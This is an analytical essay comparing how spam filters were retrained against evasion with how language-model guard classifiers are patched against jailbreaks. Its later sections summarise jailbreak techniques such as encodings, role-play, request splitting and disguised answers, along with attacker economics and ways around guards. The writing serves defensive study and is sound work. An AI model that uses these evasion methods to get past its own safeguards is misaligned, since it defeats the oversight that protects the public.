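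### Personal filters that fit people's tastes

SpamGuru combined a company-wide filter with one for each user, mainly because people disagree about what counts as spam. One employee might consider mortgage offers a nuisance, while another who wants to save money on a new home might welcome them.

Google also explains personalization by differences in what users want. Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don't*, announced that Gmail's filter could reflect individual preferences, using the example of someone who loathes the newsletters a neighbour loves. Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, also mentions newsletters. Neither post presents personalization as a way to make evasion harder.

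Personalization may make evasion harder, as Graham predicted, but none of these sources reports a test of that prediction. Attenberg and colleagues describe an experiment on stored Yahoo mail and do not report deploying their filter.

### What Gmail's figures measure

Google has published several figures for Gmail's performance in the posts by Somanchi and Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), and in *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Google, 2024).

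| Year | Google's figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Less than 0.1% of mail in the average inbox is spam, and less than 0.05% of wanted mail goes to the spam folder | Nothing |
| 2019 | New models block about 100 million more spam messages a day | The earlier filter |
| 2019 and 2022 | Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware | Nothing |
| 2024 | A language model blocks 20% more spam | The earlier filter |
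| 2024 | Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season | The year before |

Google measured all of these figures itself, on its own users' mail, and the posts from 2015, 2019 and 2022 don't explain how. The missing explanation matters most for the 0.05% false-positive rate, because people rarely look for legitimate mail in the spam folder. Segal and colleagues warn that figures based on user feedback often underestimate false positives for this reason. They also say that users tend to accept a filter's verdict on messages they don't care about, which makes the filter look more accurate than it is.

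The 2019 figures are also hard to reconcile. VentureBeat cites an earlier statement that Google protected users from 10 million spam and malicious emails a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. If the old filter blocked that many and missed less than 0.1%, at most about 14 million a day were getting through, so the new models couldn't have caught an extra 100 million, even though that is only about 0.7% of the number already blocked. Perhaps Google counted the messages in different ways, or the amount of spam had grown, although it would have had to grow about sevenfold.

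The 20% increase can't refer to all spam either, since a filter that already blocks more than 99.9% of it has almost none left to catch. It may refer to one part of the system or to a difficult kind of spam.

The figure for scams at least has a clear baseline, but it compares two holiday seasons. Google credits the features it launched over the year, but scammers could also have sent fewer scam emails, moved to text messages, or written scams that fewer people recognized. Comparison with a random group of users without the new features would have ruled out the first two explanations, though such trials have problems.

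The spam that the 2019 models caught included adverts in images, emails with hidden content, and small amounts of spam that new domains mixed in with legitimate mail. Spammers were already using images and hidden text when Goodman and colleagues wrote. Twelve years later, better filters had made these tricks less successful but had not eliminated them.

The same 2024 post reports that the language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam every day. This may matter more than the extra 20%. People still have to notice and report an attack, but if a model can check the reports, an operator can retrain sooner and may be less vulnerable to false reports. Attenberg and colleagues point out that spammers can open accounts to label their own mail as legitimate.

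### An encoder for misspelled words

The clearest published gain at Gmail came from changing how the filter represents words. Its older text classifier split words into pieces from a fixed list, so a misspelling could produce pieces that carried little information. Google (2023) announced on its security blog that Gmail's classifier had switched to a new encoder called RETVec. Google made the switch because spammers were using lookalike letters, invisible characters and added keywords to evade the filter.

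RETVec represents each character by a 24-digit binary number and reads up to 16 characters per word. A small neural network then turns the result into 256 numbers. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained this network on words from 157 languages, adding random typos to most of the words, so that different versions of a word would produce similar numbers. The classifier should therefore receive nearly the same input for "Viagra" and "vi@gra", even if it was never trained on the second spelling.

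Google reported that the change improved spam detection by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4%, and cut the use of its specialized processors by 83%. The 38% is the reduction in missed spam. In the paper's test on an internal set of production mail, with false positives held at 0.80%, the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. The old version must therefore have missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. These rates are for one model in a larger system, so they don't measure how much spam reached people's inboxes.

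This is still a substantial improvement, and the baseline is unusually good because the researchers replaced only the model's encoder. The messages presumably came from spammers who were trying to beat Gmail but hadn't yet had a chance to respond to RETVec, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain remained a month later.

RETVec is also the closest thing in these accounts to training on simulated attacks, though the differences are large. Its typos are random, while Li and colleagues' simulated spammer searched for the change that would do the filter most harm. RETVec needs no estimate of how much a change would burden the spammer, and the simulation happens only while training the encoder.

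The simulated typos may not even be the main reason it resists deliberate attacks. Bursztein and colleagues trained a small language model to sort news articles by topic, then attacked it with three programs that alter characters:

| Encoder | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece, the older encoder | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
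| RETVec without the network trained on typos | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| Full RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came from encoding characters directly. Training on typos reduced the success rate of attacks by less than one percentage point, although it helped more against random misspellings. Against the full version, 45% of attacks still succeeded.

Goodman and colleagues had described another way to cope with broken words, a compression filter, which checks whether a message compresses better using a model of spam or a model of legitimate mail. It reads a stream of characters or bits, so it doesn't need to recognize whole words. In tests it beat traditional learned filters. But its models were large and could contain pieces of real email, which is a problem for a filter that one company distributes to many others. RETVec, by contrast, is under a megabyte, and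 its encoder learned from words on public web pages.

Both results support a prediction by Fawcett, who expected the main effort in spam filtering to shift from learning algorithms to finding better features.

### Game models and random draws

None of these accounts from Microsoft, IBM and Google describes a filter that solves a game against the spammer or deliberately makes its verdict random. This is only weak evidence that nobody used such filters, because a company has little reason to reveal them and a short blog post for users is unlikely to mention an equilibrium. But the accounts suggest several reasons an operator might choose something else.

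The first problem is that a game model needs costs. Spammers' costs are private, and even the filter's own are uncertain. Fawcett shows how much this matters using one number that combines the share of spam, s, with the costs of the two mistakes. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a missed spam, that number is

s / [s + 10(1 − s)]

It can range from 0 to 1, and different filters may be best at different values. With the ratio set at ten, it went from 0.04 to 0.47 in the mailbox where spam varied between 32% and 90% within a month. The best filter could therefore change from one day to the next even if everyone agreed on the ratio, and it would vary further between users who disagreed.

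Spammers also changed features that a model based on word counts wouldn't have included, so computing the best set of good words wouldn't have helped against these changes. When providers blocked images stored on the web, spammers put the images inside the message. Providers began recognizing repeated images, so spammers randomized them, and some cut them into pieces that the mail program reassembled.

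Random verdicts would create a different problem, because providers have to deal with legitimate bulk senders. Somanchi's post introduced Gmail's Postmaster Tools, which give qualified high-volume senders data on delivery errors, spam reports and their reputation. Kumaran's 2022 post answered questions from retailers, charities and political groups about how Gmail classifies their mail. A provider can tell such senders to authenticate their messages or stop sending unwanted mail, but it would find it much harder to defend blocking a political newsletter for a random quarter of its subscribers.

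These tools also reduce secrecy. They help legitimate senders find out why their mail is going to spam, but a spammer who qualified for access could use the same information. Google evidently thinks helping legitimate senders is worth that risk.

Mail operators have little room for defenses that are slightly worse on ordinary mail, because they need to avoid false positives. Goodman and colleagues write that operators set filters very conservatively and block a message only when they are nearly certain it is spam. Instead of giving up some accuracy now to protect against a possible attack, operators can wait for the attack and then retrain within hours.

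Spreading weight evenly across features is easier to adopt, and SpamAssassin's developers did this when they set its weights by hand. They did so because they distrusted the learned weights, so the extra resistance to evasion seems to have been a side effect.

### Text or sender?

Perhaps inboxes stayed usable because providers learned which senders to trust, and none of the defenses against disguised text mattered very much. Goodman and colleagues suggest that there may be too many ways to disguise a message's content, and that filters should concentrate on things a spammer can't hide, especially the address of the sending computer.

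Gmail's description fits this explanation. In 2022, Kumaran gave a partial list of its signals, which included characteristics of the sender's IP address, the sender's domains, whether bulk senders are authenticated, and feedback from users, but not the wording of the message. Martins da Cruz and Cormack's success with headers alone also fits the explanation.

Spammers evade these checks too. In 2007, most lists of blocked addresses were updated hourly, and some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented computers that criminals had infected, for as little as $3 a month each, so a thousand new addresses cost about $3,000 a month. That is expensive compared with adding a few words to a message, but affordable for a large campaign.

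Authentication lets the receiving server check whether a message came from the domain it claims, but not whether that domain belongs to an honest sender. When Microsoft's SenderID standard appeared in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, by registering new domains and authenticating their own spam. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with the standard. This adoption made it harder to impersonate trusted senders and helped filters learn which domains had a good record.

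Mail systems usually build a sender's reputation from users' reports and from learned classifiers' judgments of earlier mail. Reputation therefore adds features that must be kept up to date, so it isn't really an alternative to retraining. Spammers do find these features harder to change than words.

There may be no single answer to how much each part contributed. Suppose text checks alone would miss 10% of spam, sender checks alone would also miss 10%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would miss 1%. Switching off either one would raise missed spam from 1% to 10%, so each appears to prevent nine-tenths of the misses. Whichever was introduced first would also appear to have stopped most of the spam, because it would have cut missed spam from 100% to 10%, while the second would have cut it only from 10% to 1%.

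An operator could still learn a lot by running the filter without its text features and then without its sender features, on the same mail and at the same false positive rate. If removing the text features made little difference, that would count strongly against the textual defenses. But the test would have to run long enough for spammers to notice, because today's spam is adapted to both kinds of check, and spammers who faced only one would put all their effort into beating it.

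### Spam written by language models

Hotoğlu and colleagues warn that spam written by language models can read like ordinary human writing, and they include AI-generated paragraphs in their attacks on six deep-learning filters. They trained the filters themselves on three public collections, the newest from 2007. Their tests can reveal weaknesses in a text classifier, but they can't show how much machine-written spam gets past a provider that also checks the sender.

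Spam written by language models will probably affect some defenses more than others. RETVec is most useful against unusual spellings, which a fluent message doesn't need. Matching filters rely on repeated text, but a model can write a different version for each recipient. Sender checks should work as well as before.

Users' reports could also become less reliable. They provide the labels for retraining, and Google also used them to measure success in its 2024 figure. If scams become harder to recognize, people will report fewer of them even if just as many arrive.

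## Patching language model safeguards compared with retraining spam filters

Companies that offer language models have a problem much like a mail provider's. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, and some users look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Many companies therefore add a guard classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that screens users' messages, the model's replies, or both. Like a spam filter, a guard scores each text and blocks it if the score is above some threshold. A successful jailbreak corresponds to a delivered spam message, and a blocked harmless request is a false positive.

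Developers can try to build a safeguard that withstands jailbreaks nobody has seen yet. They can also accept that some new jailbreaks will work and retrain the safeguard quickly after each one, as mail providers retrain their filters on new spam.

### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed the second approach in *Rapid Response* (2024) and built a benchmark for it. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even a state-of-the-art defense within hours of its release.

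The experiments used six jailbreak strategies, which included hiding a request inside another task, leading up to it over several turns, and writing it in code. Each strategy also had a variant, such as a different code, that was not used to update the defense. The targets were GPT-4o and two smaller open language models, all protected by the same guard, which checked only the user's prompt.

The update starts with one successful jailbreak from each strategy. Another language model summarizes how each jailbreak works and writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. The researchers call this "proliferation". They then train the guard further on the observed attacks, the generated ones and ordinary harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

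This reduced the success rate of the same strategies by 99.6% and of the unseen variants by 93.6%, averaged over the target models. Most of the benefit depended on the generated attacks. The average success rate across both kinds of test was 12% when only the single observed example was repeated, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of generated attacks.

They tried four other ways of using the same examples. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for blocking the attacks, much like the handwritten keyword rules in early spam filters. These patterns worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants.

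The generated attacks resemble the simulated spam that Li and colleagues used in training. However, Li's simulated spammer searched for the best way past the current filter, while proliferation imitates an attack that has already worked. Proliferation therefore doesn't require a model of the attacker's costs, but it also doesn't search for weaknesses in the updated guard. The unseen variants were fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design attacks around it. Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment also didn't test attacks adapted to the updated filter.

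The results for harmless prompts probably make the guard look slightly better than it is. The researchers took these prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that they also used to train the guard. They suggest that training on the same collection explains part of the low refusal rate. They had also filtered out inappropriate content, which probably removed some of the harmless prompts that a guard is most likely to block by mistake.

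### A guard that retrains within a day

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has used a similar process in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Staff first confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful content is getting through and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts. The system checks these and keeps every text that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some easier ones. It trains a new guard on everything kept so far, including texts from earlier updates, so that the guard still catches old attacks, which a spam filter trained only on recent messages can miss.

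The new guard goes into service only if its F-measure is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 under the old process, and includes about 2 hours of human work. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats and failed on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. These are the developers' own figures, and they count only threats that somebody noticed. The 16 to 24 hours begin when staff start confirming a threat, so they exclude the time it takes for the attack to succeed often enough that someone spots it and finds 30 examples.

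An update can also make a guard block fewer harmless prompts. Before Sangfor's update for role-play attacks, the guard caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts in the test set but blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. The updated guard caught 97.7% and blocked 1.7%. The training data included harmless role-play, so the guard could learn that role-play alone isn't a sign of an attack.

For three kinds of jailbreak, Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on attacks reproduced from other researchers' work, which the system hadn't trained on. The table gives the F-measures:

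| Kind of jailbreak | Sangfor's traffic, before update | After update | Reproduced attack, before update | After update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 77.3 | 92.4 |

The updates clearly carried over to other versions of the same attack, but less so to different attacks. The score for mathematical symbols rose only from 58.0 in the original guard to 68.7 after five updates aimed at other threats.

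*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard meant to remove the need for people to spot new attacks. To show why guards need updating, the paper reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used guard, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in an encoding absent from its training. The new guard measures how far each prompt lies from the safe and unsafe prompts it learned from, and uses unusually distant ones for an update. It reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two update steps, though the slowest case took 38.

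The method can miss harmful requests that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation, the detector never triggered, so the guard never adapted. They were comparing a rival's method with their own system, but the failure follows from the method's design. Spammers avoid detection in much the same way when they pad an advert with many words common in legitimate email.

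### A patch for Fable 5

Patching a model's safeguards can cause false positives, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new safeguard before the government lifted the controls on June 30.

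According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new guard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it can't be compared with Peng and colleagues' result for unseen variants.

Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had deliberately set the guard to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the jailbreak mostly let through requests in this "safety margin". With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the guard still hasn't reached anything dangerous.

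By September, Anthropic permitted much of what the June patch had blocked. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but a guard retrained in August reduced biology blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The next version of the model had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, partly because the company now allowed it to look for vulnerabilities.

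Mail providers start with a filter that is cautious about blocking mail and tighten it when spam gets through. Anthropic instead blocked requests broadly at first, then relaxed its safeguards as it learned to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones.

### Guards meant to hold in advance

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks before anyone has used them. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may and may not help with, and language models turn these rules into training examples. The main goal is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field such as chemical or biological weapons.

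The first version of Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that about 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it. Outside testers later found one universal jailbreak through a bounty program.

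Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the older design, which judged prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request through a long, harmless text, or have the model answer in language that looked innocent when read without the prompt. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computing time, they later put a less compute-intensive check in front of it.

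In the final version, this first check is a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores.

Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

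| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One guard for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheaper guard first | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

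Results also depend on who does the testing. No tester in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got the system in the third row to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing like the bounty program's, but it too might have done worse against those experts.

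Like the better spam ensembles, the design combines checks that complement each other. The verdicts of the probe and the second classifier were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary guards, so combining them helped more. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can control a prompt's wording much more easily than the model's internal activations. Sender checks in mail systems have a similar advantage. But the design shares the weakness of SpamGuru's shortcut, because an attack that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the second classifier.

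### Do jailbreaks suit retraining?

Retraining a spam filter works well if attacks repeat, people notice failures quickly, the update also stops variants of those attacks, and little harm happens before the update. Jailbreaks only partly meet these conditions.

Many jailbreaks repeat because people share them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) is a benchmark of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Its jailbreaks come from saved copies of a website that listed current ones. Old techniques also still work on models whose developers haven't defended against them. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and tested them on four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

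However, someone who finds a jailbreak privately and needs only a few answers has no reason to share it or use it often. Developers then have few examples to build a patch from, just as there are few examples to train a spam filter on when a fraud targets one person.

Jailbreaks are much harder to notice than missed spam, because the person who receives a jailbroken answer asked for it and has little reason to report it, as a spam recipient might. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can detect harmful answers after sending them, for instance with a slower classifier or human reviewers. If that check misses an attack, the developer won't know to update the safeguards against it.

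Developers can also look for failures in stored customer data. Anthropic keeps this data for 30 days, partly to study and stop jailbreaks, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Storing the data reduces customers' privacy, and Anthropic later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention until it could offer a monitoring system that keeps the data under the customer's control.

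Outside researchers also find jailbreaks, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report them. Even then, developers set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave, who co-wrote the piece, leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers.

*JailbreaksOverTime* proposed retraining a detector on its own predictions, since human labels are expensive. A confident mistake can then become a false label, as in the spam-blog ensemble that Chinavle and colleagues built. The paper also proposed a monitor that avoids this problem. As *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) summarizes it, the monitor identifies a jailbreak by checking whether it makes the model answer requests already known to be harmful. This doesn't require a complaint from a recipient, but it presumably works only if the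 jailbreak can be separated from the attacker's own question and used with other requests.

*GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) regularly searches for new public jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds them to its knowledge bases without human help. It can therefore prepare for a published attack before anyone uses it against the system. It can't learn about secret attacks this way, and it judges datasets partly by their popularity, which an attacker might be able to inflate. Ming and colleagues keep a human confirmation step in Sangfor's system, partly to make that system hard to poison.

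There is fairly good evidence that a patch also stops variants of an attack. Peng and colleagues' guard stopped most of the variants it had never seen, and Sangfor's updates worked on attacks from other research groups. But in both cases the attacks already existed. In a stronger test, skilled people would search for a new way past the updated guard, and this would be repeated over several rounds. If each round took them longer than the last, the developer would be making progress rather than only keeping up.

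### One answer or a million deliveries

The last condition, that little harm happens before the update, depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer has to deliver an enormous number of messages to make money, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only a few answers.

Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts. Against a spam filter that effective, the spammer in the running example would spend 3 units disguising each message and earn an average of 0.04 units, so spamming would be unprofitable. But someone who needs only one answer from a language model can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, similar attempts tend to fail together, so the attacker would have to vary them.

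*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding one. The $14,200 figure is a lower limit for one fairly basic method, and a skilled attacker might find a universal jailbreak for less. Even so, the difference is large enough to discourage many people from attacking the stronger models.

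Attackers blocked by a patch may use a weaker model instead. A spammer who wants to reach Gmail users has to get past Gmail's filter, however bad other providers' filters are, but someone looking for dangerous information can get it from any model that can provide it. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. A patch at one company protects against misuse of abilities that only its model has, but does much less to prevent misuse of abilities that several models share.

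Attackers also get faster feedback from a language model, because a jailbreaker sees the answer at once, while a spammer needs test accounts to check whether a message gets through. Fable 5 tells users when it has blocked a request and passed it to another model. These notices help legitimate users as well as attackers, as do Gmail's tools for bulk senders and Anthropic's published list of the cyber misuse its guard is and isn't meant to stop.

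The developer also sees the failed attempts and can act on them. If it closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has less than a 10% chance of succeeding before losing the account. But attackers can open more accounts, and the rule needs an accurate guard. When Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, a biologist doing ordinary work could have had ten requests blocked in a morning.

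A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, much as disguising an advert weakens its sales pitch. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks that split up requests and disguised answers. A jailbreak's success rate may therefore greatly overstate its value to an attacker who needs reliable technical instructions. But since one jailbreak reduced accuracy less than the other, attackers may be able to find others that reduce it even less.

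### How much should a guard block?

Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated deleting a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as letting spam through, and at that ratio a filter should block only near-certain spam. For the most dangerous requests to a language model, the ratio may be reversed. If missing one is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, the guard should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. A company could therefore reasonably block nearly all biology questions for a while. The same ratio would be far too strict for less harmful requests, such as one for a rude poem.

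Wrongly blocking a request can also do less harm than wrongly filtering an email, because the user sees the block immediately and can rephrase the request or ask elsewhere, while someone whose mail goes missing may never find out. Fable 5 reduces the harm further by passing blocked requests to a less capable model, which will often be good enough for a harmless question.

The newest Constitutional Classifiers refused only 0.05% of production traffic, but that is still 5,000 requests in every ten million. Google claimed the same figure in 2015 as the upper limit on Gmail's false positives. A chemist or security researcher will be blocked by a safeguard far more often than somebody planning a holiday, so an average over all traffic can hide a serious problem for the people who most need the model's technical help.

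### When is a patch enough?

Peng and colleagues give a good reason to prefer patching. Years of work on defenses meant to stop every attack have produced few that lasted, and a guard that can learn from one example doesn't need to cover every attack in advance. Patching is most useful against widely used attacks, because these spread publicly. For misuse such as insults, gambling advice or mass-produced scams, a few days of failures do limited damage, and a quick update prevents most further damage.

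The argument for rapid response weakens as a single answer becomes more harmful. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 50 times a day. They get 150 answers if the developer takes three days to stop it, and about 33 if the developer takes 16 hours. This is a large improvement for low-level misuse, but 33 answers are still far too many if one complete answer would help someone build a biological weapon. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate on its own when one output can cause substantial harm.

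They add that the danger is lower if an attacker needs a long series of answers, or if people usually try a jailbreak on something trivial before using it for something serious, because either would give the developer time to notice. Neither is certain, and a careful attacker could test a jailbreak on harmless questions that the guard blocks, so even a reviewer who read the conversation might see no reason to worry.

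Developers also need to decide which jailbreaks to patch first. Anthropic has proposed rating them by how much new capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a similar draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The draft scores four similar factors from 0 to 3 each and gives the most weight to new capability. The group was accepting comments until December 21, 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

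Such ratings can get the worst jailbreaks patched sooner, but only after somebody has found them. For the most severe misuse, the developer needs its own testers to find the attack first so that it can patch the guard before any harm occurs. A mail provider that waits for users' complaints can't do this. The developer is more likely to catch an attack in time if the guard is already hard to beat. If a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours and thousands of failed attempts to find, the developer has time to notice someone trying, whereas one that takes ten minutes may succeed before anyone looks.
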